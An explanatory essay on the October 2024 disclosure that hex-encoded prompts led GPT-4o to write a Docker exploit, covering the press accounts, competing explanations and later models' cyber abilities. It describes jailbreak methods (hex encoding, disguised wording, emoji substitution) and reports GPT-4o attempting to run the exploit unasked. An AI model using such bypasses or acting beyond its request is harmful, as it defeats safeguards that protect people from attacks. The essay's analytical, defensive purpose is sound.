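# The October 2024 disclosure that hex-encoded instructions led GPT-4o to write a Docker exploit

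## What was disclosed and how the press reported it

On 28 October 2024, Marco Figueroa disclosed a way around the safety measures in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. He managed 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, and published the finding on its blog. GPT-4o declined to write attack code for a known software flaw when a user asked in plain words, but wrote the code when the request was in hexadecimal, a common way of writing computer data as digits and letters. Security news sites reported the finding within days.

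### Guardrails, jailbreaks and hexadecimal

Companies that offer chatbots train their models to decline certain requests, and may also add separate programs that check what users type and what the model answers. These measures are called guardrails. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its guardrails should prevent.

The press used the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. In *Mozilla*, an article for the news site Dark Reading, Nelson calls Figueroa's method a "prompt-injection technique", and SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak* treats prompt injection as the general name for tricks that deceive a chatbot. Mozilla's *0Din*, Figueroa's own introduction to the program, distinguishes a guardrail jailbreak, which bypasses safety measures to make the AI do something harmful, from prompt injection, which inserts malicious input to subvert what the AI is meant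 to be doing. By that distinction the hex method is a jailbreak, because the user was seeking forbidden output for himself and not hijacking a task that someone else had set.

Programmers use hexadecimal, or hex, every day, and it was not invented for evasion. Computers store plain English text as numbers, with one byte (eight binary digits) per letter. Long rows of ones and zeros are tedious to read, so programmers split each byte into two halves of four digits. Each half has sixteen possible patterns, and hex gives each pattern its own symbol, from 0 to 9 and then A to F. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for encodings of this kind, specifies the procedure.

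A computer stores the letter c as the number 99, which in binary is 0110 0011. The first half is 6 and the second is 3, so c in hex is 63. In the same way, a becomes 61 and t becomes 74, so the word "cat" in hex is 63 61 74. The encoding doubles the length of the text but preserves its content, so anyone with a table of the letter codes can convert it back.

Hex encoding has no key, so anyone can decode it. Josefsson warns that such encodings hide recognisable information from the eye but provide no confidentiality. In his example, someone posts the record of a network exchange to illustrate an unrelated problem and accidentally reveals a password that only looked scrambled. A request in hex looks different from the same request in English to a person skimming it or a program checking for particular words, but GPT-4o could still read it.

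### The program behind the disclosure

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find and report flaws in a product. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, the statement that launched 0DIN, traces the idea to Netscape, which offered bounties on its Navigator browser in the mid-1990s. The statement then follows it to the middlemen iDefense (from 2002) and TippingPoint (from 2005), whose programs accepted reports of flaws in many vendors' products.

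Mozilla launched 0DIN to pay for flaws found in AI models, which it saw as a gap in existing bounty programs. Some AI companies already paid bounties, but only for defects in the supporting software. Others had opened their models to bounty hunters for a limited time, which Mozilla thought helped those companies' own products but did little for the underlying technology. 0DIN stands for 0Day Investigative Network; a "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker has had no time to fix. According to SecurityWeek, the program launched in June 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for critical findings.

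On 17 October 2024, eleven days before the hex disclosure, Figueroa (2024) announced in *0Din Portal Launch* a website where researchers could submit flaws and follow their progress, with at least two staff members reviewing each report. He also promised a blog post every Thursday to present the best finds and teach readers how to find flaws themselves. The portal announcement and the hex disclosure appear next to each other on 0DIN's blog, both under Figueroa's name. It seems fair to read the disclosure partly as a demonstration of the kind of work the portal was meant to attract.

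The bypass was in-house work, not an outsider's paid submission. SecurityWeek found it unclear how much such a jailbreak would be worth. Figueroa probably would have earned nothing for it, since 0DIN's current terms, last updated in October 2026, exclude Mozilla's own employees. Those terms also rate guardrail jailbreaks from low to high severity, with maximum payments of $500 to $5,000, and reserve the $15,000 for severe flaws, such as one that lets an outsider copy a closed model. The 2024 terms may have differed.

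None of this makes the finding wrong, but it may have affected how thoroughly the finding was checked. An outsider's report would have gone to two reviewers at 0DIN with no stake in it. There is no account of whether anyone reviewed Figueroa's. Mozilla also stands to gain from attention to AI's weaknesses, and more so now than then, because 0DIN now describes its work as paying researchers to find how AI breaks and turning their findings into security products.

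### What Figueroa reported

Figueroa chose CVE-2024-41110, a flaw in Docker, widely used software for running programs in isolated compartments. A CVE is the public identifier for a known software flaw. An exploit is code that makes use of a flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real.

According to SecurityWeek, when GPT-4o was asked outright for an exploit for a named CVE, it replied that the request violated OpenAI's usage policies. When the request was in hex, GPT-4o decoded it and carried out the instruction, producing a Python program. Nelson reports that this took "a minute flat".

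The request that succeeded differed from the one that failed in at least two ways. It was encoded in hex, and Nelson mentions that Figueroa also disguised part of the wording underneath the hex to make a refusal less likely. None of the press accounts reports what happened when he tried either change alone, so the published evidence cannot show that the hex was the only reason the request succeeded, though it may well have been the main one.

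After writing the exploit, GPT-4o tried to run it "against itself", as Figueroa put it. "There wasn't any instruction that specifically said to execute it," he told Nelson, adding that he had only wanted the code printed and did not know why the model went further.

This was probably less alarming than it sounds. ChatGPT could run Python in a built-in sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from everything else. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quotes OpenAI's rules, under which running code inside the sandbox is "an intended product feature" and not a security flaw. Figueroa's case was odd because the model ran the code without being asked, and it should not have written that code at all. None of the press accounts reports that the code got out of the sandbox, or that the sandbox contained a vulnerable copy of Docker.

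SecurityWeek also describes a second bypass, in which emojis replaced some of the words in a request. GPT-4o responded with a Python tool for SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and an SQL injection attack inserts commands into a field such as a website's search box so that the database behind it runs them.

SecurityWeek calls the emoji trick "another encoding technique", but emojis, unlike hex, have no fixed translation. A simple program can convert hex back to exactly one text, whereas the model has to infer from context what a user means by emojis. If both methods worked, all they have in common is that the request was not in ordinary language, which is a much broader category than hexadecimal. The evidence for the emoji version is thinner, because SecurityWeek does not say whether GPT-4o refused the same request in plain words or whether the tool it wrote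 was any good.

### How the accounts differ

Two smaller accounts appeared in addition to those by SecurityWeek and Nelson. Constantinescu (2024) wrote up the finding on 30 October for the antivirus company Bitdefender, in *Security Researchers Bypass ChatGPT's Limits with Hex Trick*. Candid.Technology's *ChatGPT generates harmful codes via hexadecimal prompts* is a short news item built around quotations from the blog post.

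| Account | What it added | Likeness to an earlier exploit | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | The emoji bypass; its own attempt to repeat the results | Not mentioned | The model attempted it |
| Nelson | An interview with Figueroa; a request to OpenAI for comment | Similar, but not exactly alike | The model attempted it, unasked |
| Constantinescu | Some background on the Docker flaw | Closely resembling | Not mentioned |
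| Candid.Technology | Figueroa's remark that it was like "watching a robot going rogue" | Not mentioned | The model did it |

Everything in the four rows about what GPT-4o did on the day comes from Figueroa, through his post or Nelson's interview, so they are not four independent confirmations. Nelson was still waiting for OpenAI's comment when the article was published, and the other three don't mention contacting the company. Only SecurityWeek reports having tried the bypasses, and by then neither worked.

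Accounts differ on whether GPT-4o ran the exploit or only attempted to, but both descriptions may be accurate. A script can start, find nothing to attack and stop, in which case the model ran the exploit but the attack didn't succeed. "Attempted" is the safer word, since no account describes any effect.

A proof of concept for the same Docker flaw was already public, and it is unclear how closely GPT-4o's exploit resembled it. A near copy would be weaker evidence of GPT-4o's skill than original code. Nelson's wording slightly suggests that the two programs differ and Constantinescu's that they are similar, but neither writer compares them or says how much code they share. Constantinescu also dates the earlier exploit to "five months prior", which would be about May 2024 if counted from October. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that the flaw was patched in July,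 so the date may be a mistake.

Accounts also differ on which models were affected. According to the one-line summary on 0DIN's blog, the technique worked on "ChatGPT-4o and other popular AI models". SecurityWeek and Nelson report success only with GPT-4o, and no press account names another model on which the technique worked. Figueroa told Nelson that he had much more trouble using the same tactics on models from Anthropic, a rival company. Until someone names the other models, the finding is best treated as applying only to GPT-4o.

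Interest lasted a little beyond the first week. Figueroa discussed his career and jailbreaks, including hexadecimal encoding, on Cyber Security Today's podcast episode of 9 November, *Mozilla's GenAI Bug Bounty And Education Program* (2024). The episode also covered Deceptive Delight, a technique from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks that hides a forbidden topic in an innocent story. SecurityWeek had also mentioned that technique as one of many jailbreaks made public in recent months. Figueroa's jailbreak was unusual mainly because it seemed to require so little from the user.

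### What the accounts leave out

None of the four accounts reports when Mozilla told OpenAI about the bypass, or whether it did so before publishing. 0DIN's current terms allow it to publish details of a model flaw once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. The coverage does not show whether the program followed that rule in October 2024 and applied it to its own manager's discovery.

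The accounts also omit the number of attempts. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A single success shows that the bypass was possible, but it would take a success rate from a known number of tries to show whether someone else copying the method could have relied on it. No account gives that rate, or how often GPT-4o refused the plain request, which would be the natural comparison.

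Nelson calls the code "a working exploit" and Constantinescu calls it "functional", but neither reports that anyone outside 0DIN tested it on a vulnerable installation of Docker.

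## The argument that the bypass exposed a serious defect

Figueroa's case rests on GPT-4o refusing a request and then granting it once he had rewritten it, although the purpose was the same both times. It doesn't depend on the use of hexadecimal or Docker. If the wording of a request decides whether a model refuses it, the guardrail protects against certain phrasings rather than harms. It will mostly stop people who ask plainly, which attackers have good reason to avoid doing.

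The exploit may have been of little use to an attacker. Lyons, who covered the disclosure for the news site The Register, quotes Figueroa describing it as "almost identical" to one already public. But the same weakness could affect other requests. A failed refusal does little harm when a chatbot can only rework public code, but it would be far more serious in a model that can find new flaws. Refusals may also be easier to get around in a more capable model, since it can read more encodings.

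### Figueroa's diagnosis and remedies

In one of his two explanations, given in an interview with Nelson, Figueroa described the protection as "just word filters". A word filter searches text for listed words or patterns and blocks the text if it finds one. Unusual spelling or hex encoding can defeat it. According to Bild's summary of the finding in *Making ChatGPT Go off the Rails*, the hex got past a first layer of guardrails that matched patterns in plain text.

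His other explanation is that GPT-4o follows instructions one step at a time and "lacks deep context awareness" of where the steps lead. Decoding a string of digits is harmless, and so is reading about a published flaw. On this account, GPT-4o found nothing wrong with any single step and never assessed the task as a whole.

To address these problems, Figueroa recommended that developers get better at detecting encoded content, whether in hex or in base64 (a similar encoding with 64 symbols), and build models that assess a multi-step task as a whole.

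Neither explanation quite fits what Figueroa reported. The decoded instruction was a request for an exploit, which GPT-4o refused to write when he asked outright, so a model that judged every step in isolation should still have stopped at that one. The word-filter explanation doesn't easily explain why Figueroa also disguised some of the wording within the hex-encoded instruction. A filter on the typed text could not have detected that wording, so the disguise only made sense if the model or a check on its output might react to it after decoding.

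### The charge against OpenAI

Figueroa thought the weakness existed because OpenAI had put innovation before security. "To me, they don't care. It just feels like that," he told Nelson. He attributed the greater resistance of Anthropic's models to two checks, a "prompt firewall" on inputs and a filter on outputs, which he estimated made a bypass "10 times more difficult".

Both claims are his opinion. He tests models for a living, so his impression is some evidence, but Nelson's article gives no count of the attempts behind the comparison, and "10 times" is probably a figure of speech. It would also be hard to tell from outside whether the difference came from Anthropic's filters or from the underlying model being better at refusing.

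The contrast between the companies was less sharp than he suggested. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety document published that August, describes a model trained to refuse, with classifiers added to block certain outputs. For voice conversations, OpenAI ran a classifier over transcripts of both the user's words and the model's. The card's examples include violent speech and copyrighted music but not exploit code, though OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive. The company also used more than 100 outside testers, whose fields included cybersecurity and steganography, the hiding of messages, so it doesn't seem to have been indifferent. But the testing concentrated on speech, the new feature, which partly supports a milder version of his complaint.

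### Filters and refusal training

A word filter checks text against a list that someone has written, without interpreting what the text means. Refusal training changes the model instead. Developers show it harmful requests and reward it for declining them, hoping it will also decline harmful requests that were not in its training.

OpenAI relied heavily on training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which covers GPT-4o's predecessor, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main method for shaping the model's behaviour after its general training. In this method, people's judgements of answers steer the model. A second model supplied an extra reward signal to encourage appropriate refusals. OpenAI used a word list to find erotic text to remove from the training data, but this did not screen users' requests.

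So describing the guardrails as "just word filters" is probably wrong if taken literally. Figueroa inferred this from the model's behavior, and a trained guardrail can behave very much like a word filter. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that the separate models developers use to screen requests often rely on particular keywords. These models perform significantly worse when the keywords change.

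*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests how this could happen inside a model, using "vulnerability" and "exploit" as example words. Such words appear often in the harmful examples used for training. Noticing a word is easier than working out what a person intends, so the model learns the word first. It then gets most of the training examples right, which leaves few errors to teach it about intent. This explanation is an intuition about a later type of model, not a finding about GPT-4o, but it would account for what Figueroa saw even if GPT-4o had no list of banned words.

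### Why a model may understand a request and still not refuse it

A rival account explains the hex bypass without relying on a filter. It starts with GPT-4o's general training, in which the model learned to read hex because hex is common in web pages and computer code.

Refusal training came after pretraining and covered much less. Its examples are mostly requests in ordinary language, and it covers even those unevenly. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 report that it had not robustly tested whether its safety measures worked in other languages.

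A request in hex looks like material the model has learned to decode and very little like material it has learned to refuse, so the model decodes it and carries on. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this failure mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training does not extend to some kinds of input the model can handle. The paper also argues that making models bigger would not fix the problem, and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This supports Figueroa's larger point, although it explains the failure differently than he did.

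Refusals sometimes carry over to a new format. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech, GPT-4o's answers were safe 93% of the time, compared with 95% for text. But GPT-4o's training included a lot of audio, so its refusals may have carried over because spoken English was already familiar. The spoken tests also left out or reworded material that is awkward to read aloud, such as code.

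The gap has not closed since then. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when a current frontier model controls a robot. The study used small samples and only one wording per task, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

### What models know and fail to use

A model that complies with an unfamiliar harmful request may not recognise the harm, or it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which explanation was correct.

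The researchers started with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, without safety training. In the main experiment, they trained it on 5,000 illegal requests, each paired with a short refusal, and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They tested it on plainly worded harmful requests and on four types of jailbreak that the training had not covered. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe.

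The researchers also ran a "best-of-N" test, in which the model answers the same request N times and the attack counts as a failure if any answer is safe. If the model could not recognise the harm at all, extra attempts should make little difference.

Finally, they trained other copies of Llama to reason about safety before answering. The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of guidelines, had it write example reasoning, and kept only the examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the training data so that the model would learn to reason this way without being shown them.

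The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | 8B, refusal training | 8B, refusal training, best of 64 | 8B, safety reasoning | 70B, refusal training | 70B, safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Popular jailbreak templates | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past-tense requests | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
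| Persuasion | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Refusal training worked almost perfectly on requests like those in the training set but badly on everything else. Safety reasoning cut the average success rate of the four jailbreaks from about 61% to 16% in the smaller model, and from about 69% to 15% in the larger one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have enough safety knowledge, but that training on short refusals teaches them superficial shortcuts instead of getting them to use it.

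They frame this with a standard result from learning theory, in simplified form:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance between the two + a remainder

The "distance" is how differently the model represents the two kinds of input internally. Refusal training makes the first term small, as the results for plain requests show, but does little to reduce the distance. When the researchers plotted the models' internal representations, the jailbreaks were among the helpful requests, far from the plain harmful ones. After safety reasoning, almost all the attacks separated from the helpful requests.

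The best-of-N result is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule is so lenient. A model that gives a safe answer only 5% of the time, independently on each try, would still produce at least one safe answer in 64 tries about 96% of the time, so the test would count nearly every attack as a failure. The result therefore shows that the model can produce a refusal, but not that it can reliably recognize when to refuse. A real attacker with 64 tries would need only one unsafe answer. The gains from safety reasoning are more convincing because they come from single answers.

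The refusal-trained models were also fairly easy targets. Meta's own finished version of the earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on only 2% of the jailbreak templates and none of the pretend ciphers. Adding safety reasoning to that model lowered its failure rate on persuasion attacks only from 32% to 26%. The very high failure rates in the table therefore reflect basic refusal training, probably much simpler than what OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

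The paper also did not test hex. Despite its name, the cipher jailbreak is a role-play that makes the model treat the conversation as if it were in code, so the model has nothing to decode. The paper makes the rival account of Figueroa's bypass more plausible, but only by analogy.

### What would tell the diagnoses apart

If the weak point was a filter, the simplest repair is to decode the text before filtering it. This is easy for hex and much harder for emojis. Decoding would also help under the rival account, because it turns an unfamiliar request into a familiar one, but only for codes that someone has anticipated. A more general repair would have to change how the model arrives at a response. Safety reasoning and OpenAI's similar method, deliberative alignment, are two candidates. A third is to train the model to give safe answers rather than to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI had adopted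 that approach by 2025. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking was trained this way, while o3 had refusal training.

Figueroa's second remedy, assessing the task as a whole, matters most if GPT-4o's safeguards failed because the work was split into steps. A simple experiment could have tested this by giving the model the same task in four versions (plain or encoded, whole or in steps), with many attempts at each. If the plain version worked in steps, that would identify the splitting as the cause, while if the encoded version worked as a whole, that would identify the encoding. None of the press accounts reports such a comparison.

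Distinguishing a word filter from refusal training requires different tests, which can be written in plain English. A word filter should block harmless questions that contain alarming words and pass harmful ones that avoid them. A model that recognizes harm in plain English but not in encoded text should handle both kinds of question correctly and fail only on encoded requests. However, these tests could not distinguish a filter from a trained model that has learned to react to words, because both would give the same results.

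Tests of encoded harmful requests also need encoded harmless ones as a control. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent both kinds to four small open models, in plain text and with the letters swapped for lookalike characters. One version of Llama refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both with the lookalike characters. A test using only harmful requests would have appeared to show an improvement, even though the model had stopped telling the two apart. Qwen, another of the four, refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, so it still distinguished between them to some extent. These models erred towards refusing, whereas GPT-4o complied, and the study covered only small models. But the results suggest that if GPT-4o later refused Figueroa's hex request, that would not by itself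 prove it had learned to recognise the harm in it.

Examining a model's internal signals might help, though the methods are not yet reliable. *HARC* (2026) reports that in two small open models the signals for "this is harmful" and "refuse" are partly separate. A jailbreak might therefore suppress the refusal even when the model recognizes the request as harmful, in which case better detection of harmful content would not fix the problem. But *The Illusion of Intent* found that simple detectors that read such internal signals may be relying on keywords. When the researchers removed the telltale words, the detectors' score for ranking harmful requests above harmless ones fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing.

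## The argument that little harm was at stake

One argument for playing down Figueroa's finding is that an attacker would have gained little from it, even though GPT-4o wrote something it was supposed to refuse. The code targeted a flaw that Docker had repaired three months earlier and that only some installations had ever exposed. According to the press, another researcher had already published an exploit for it. Most of this argument holds up, but the claim about the earlier exploit is less certain than the coverage suggests.

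### The Docker flaw

Docker Engine carries out users' commands through a background program. By default, anyone who can reach that program can run any command, as Docker explains in its security advisory. Organisations that want finer control can add authorization plugins, which approve or deny each command. The flaw let a caller bypass these plugins, so someone with limited rights could gain much wider ones.

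The flaw was discovered in 2018. Docker fixed it in January 2019 but left the fix out of later versions, and nobody noticed the omission until April 2024. Docker released patches on 23 July 2024, 97 days before Figueroa's disclosure.

OSV's *CVE-2024-41110* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives this one a severity of 9.9 out of 10. Docker's advisory nevertheless calls the likelihood of exploitation "low". Both can be right. The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how much damage a successful attack would do and how easy the attack is on a system that has the flaw. For flaws whose effects spread beyond the component that contains them, as here, the formula is:

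score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The Docker flaw scores 6.05 for impact, the maximum, and 3.11 for exploitability, which the formula combines into 9.9. The overall score falls short of 10 because the attacker needs some access to begin with. The formula does not include how many systems are exposed or whether anyone is attacking them.

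Only installations that relied on authorization plugins were at risk. Docker Desktop, the version for developers' own machines, doesn't include any by default, and an attacker would usually need to have access to the machine already. The Linux company Red Hat ships no such plugin with its container tools, according to its *CVE-2024-41110*. In an assessment dated 26 July 2024 and reproduced in the public database GCVE (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the potential damage as "total", but it recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack.

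However, many people don't install patches, and some couldn't have done so promptly. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced its fix for Debian 11 only in October 2024, the month of Figueroa's disclosure. Debian's *CVE-2024-41110* still lists Debian 11's original package as vulnerable, so a Debian 11 machine without security updates still has the flaw.

EPSS gives some idea of the remaining risk. Strobes' *CVE-2024-41110* explains that it estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In June 2026, almost two years after the patch, GCVE showed an estimate of 3.3% for the Docker flaw. That is higher than the estimates for about 87% of the flaws EPSS covers, but still small. An attacker would have needed to find an unpatched Docker Engine that relied on a plugin and to have enough access to send it commands, and an exploit from GPT-4o would have provided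 neither.

### Whether an exploit was already public

The argument also depends on uplift, the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what they could already get elsewhere. If a working exploit for the same flaw could already be found with a web search, GPT-4o provided very little uplift. The press credited the earlier exploit to the researcher Sean Kilfoy. Lyons and Constantinescu both dated it to about May 2024, but that date is doubtful.

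That was two months before Docker released its patches, and the flaw had no public identifier yet. According to GCVE, GitHub reserved the number CVE-2024-41110 only on 15 July. An exploit published in May would have revealed an unpatched flaw in some of the world's most widely used server software, which would have been a much bigger story than a chatbot copying the exploit. CISA's July assessment also counts against an early exploit, because it rated exploitation as "none", meaning that the agency knew of no attacks and no public proof of concept.

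The mix-up has a plausible explanation. On 20 May 2024 CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, logged an alert about a proof of concept for CVE-2024-4323 from a GitHub user called "skilfoy". OSV's *CVE-2024-4323* (2024) describes the vulnerability as a memory flaw in Fluent Bit, a program that collects log files. If skilfoy is Sean Kilfoy, as the name suggests, his May 2024 exploit had nothing to do with Docker's plugins.

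Kilfoy may also have written a Docker exploit later. EIP's *CVE-2024-41110*, an index of public exploits, lists only two tools for the Docker flaw. Neither is his, and both only check whether a system is vulnerable. But such indexes miss some exploits, so his absence from this one is weak evidence that he didn't write one.

If Kilfoy did publish a Docker exploit before late October and the press only got its date wrong, the low-uplift argument still holds. If Figueroa compared GPT-4o's program with the Fluent Bit exploit, that undermines his account as much as his critics' argument, because code "almost identical" to an attack on Fluent Bit probably would not work against Docker. If no Docker exploit was public at all, GPT-4o may have written one from a description of the flaw, which would be more impressive than either side assumed.

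Plenty of information about the flaw was public even without Kilfoy's code. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, according to its system card, so the model must have got its details of the flaw from the web or from Figueroa. A skilled attacker could also have compared Docker's public patches with the older code to see what had changed, and so had little need of a chatbot in 2024.

An unskilled attacker might have had more use for a chatbot-written exploit than a skilled attacker would. Anyone using a public exploit has to find it, adapt it to the target and repair it when it fails. They also have to check that it is genuine, because some supposed exploits contain malware aimed at whoever runs them. A chatbot that helps with all this lowers the skill needed, even if every fact it uses is already public. I think this is the best general reply to the argument that such help adds little,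 but the Docker flaw is a poor example, since a novice would rarely have had the necessary access to a vulnerable system.

A bypass that works for a public exploit may also work for one that nobody has published. Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT Creates Working Exploit for CVEs Before Public PoCs Released* reported that in 2025 the security researcher Matt Keeley used GPT-4 to write a working exploit for a newly announced flaw in Erlang/OTP, a software platform. There was no public exploit to copy. By Keeley's account, the model worked from the description of the flaw and the published fix, and debugged its own code.

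### What GPT-4o could do, and for whom

In GPT-4o's August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low, the lowest of four levels. Testers gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 1% of the professional-level tasks.

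These scores suggest that GPT-4o could not have done much with the exploit by itself. A human attacker would have had to find a target, get access to it and decide what to do once inside. The scores don't rule out a working Docker exploit, because a capture-the-flag player usually has to discover the flaw, whereas Docker had published a description of this one.

The person asking might not have been an attacker. Security staff write exploits to check whether a patch works or whether their own systems are exposed, and the code is the same whoever runs it. In their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model's output will do harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. Their example is a phishing email, which may read like any other message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the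 linked page or the attachment, which the model isn't given. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the company offered vetted experts a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Vetting lets a company consider who is asking, which it can't reliably infer from the request.

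Still, the argument from context doesn't excuse the hex bypass, because it is hard to think of a policy under which the model should refuse a request in plain English but comply with the same request in hex. If most people who ask for exploits have good reasons, GPT-4o was wrong to refuse the plain request, and the guardrail mainly inconvenienced honest users who didn't think to encode their requests. If GPT-4o was right to refuse, the bypass defeated a useful protection.

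### How the stakes have changed

The part of the argument that rests on GPT-4o's weakness is much less convincing for newer models. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025. The expert tasks typically require ten or more years of experience.

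The institute also measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold a year.

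In March 2026 Anthropic published a result worth comparing with the Docker case. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that when they asked the model to write exploits as well, it succeeded in two cases, after hundreds of attempts on dozens of flaws. Claude had discovered these flaws itself, so it was not reworking somebody else's published attack.

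The researchers made about 350 attempts and acknowledge that the test was artificial. They had removed some of a modern browser's security features, so the exploit would not have worked against an ordinary copy of Firefox. Claude also did not produce a "full chain", a series of exploits that together break out of the browser's sandbox and do real damage. But five other Claude models failed the same test completely, and Ben Asher and colleagues took the result as an early warning.

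Later models went well beyond this. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, as Figueroa had asked GPT-4o to do. In a separate test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* covers a researcher outside the AI companies who released exploits for undisclosed flaws in projects including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player. The researcher claimed to have used OpenAI's models to automate fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until something breaks.

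Writing an exploit is only one step in an attack, and models can now do the other steps as well. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

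| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

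Some of the test conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user can do with the public versions. But this makes the test more informative about the stakes of a jailbreak, because it shows roughly what someone could gain by getting past the safeguards completely. By comparison, the 2024 jailbreak produced a program for attacking a patched flaw.

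OpenAI's ratings have risen accordingly. A model can reach the company's "Critical" threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November 2026. The ratings went from one end of the scale to the other in 27 months, though GPT-4o's "low" isn't strictly comparable because OpenAI revised its rating system in 2025.

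Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

A modern version of the low-uplift argument is that a wrongdoer may not need to jailbreak ChatGPT, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. A jailbreak adds little if a free model can do the same job. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and its later tests found a smaller gap. But the institute cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Until they do, a bypass of the strongest closed models could give an attacker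 help that no public exploit or free model provides.

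## OpenAI's handling, and whether encoded requests can be guarded against as a class

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the hex bypass, in October 2024 or since. The only sign that it acted is indirect. SecurityWeek couldn't get either bypass to work and concluded that OpenAI had patched them.

### Whether OpenAI patched the bypass

That conclusion was reasonable, because Figueroa's published prompts showed OpenAI exactly what to block, and two quite different tricks had stopped working at about the same time.

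It isn't proof, though, because a working jailbreak can fail several times in a row by chance. If a jailbreak works in a share p of attempts, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A jailbreak that worked 30% of the time would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. SecurityWeek doesn't report how many times it tried, and nobody has published the original success rate, so this chance can't be calculated for its test.

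If OpenAI did change something, it could have blocked the published wording, trained the model further against encoded text, or made a routine update for other reasons. Testing new wordings and other encodings would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but SecurityWeek mentions only the jailbreaks that Figueroa had disclosed.

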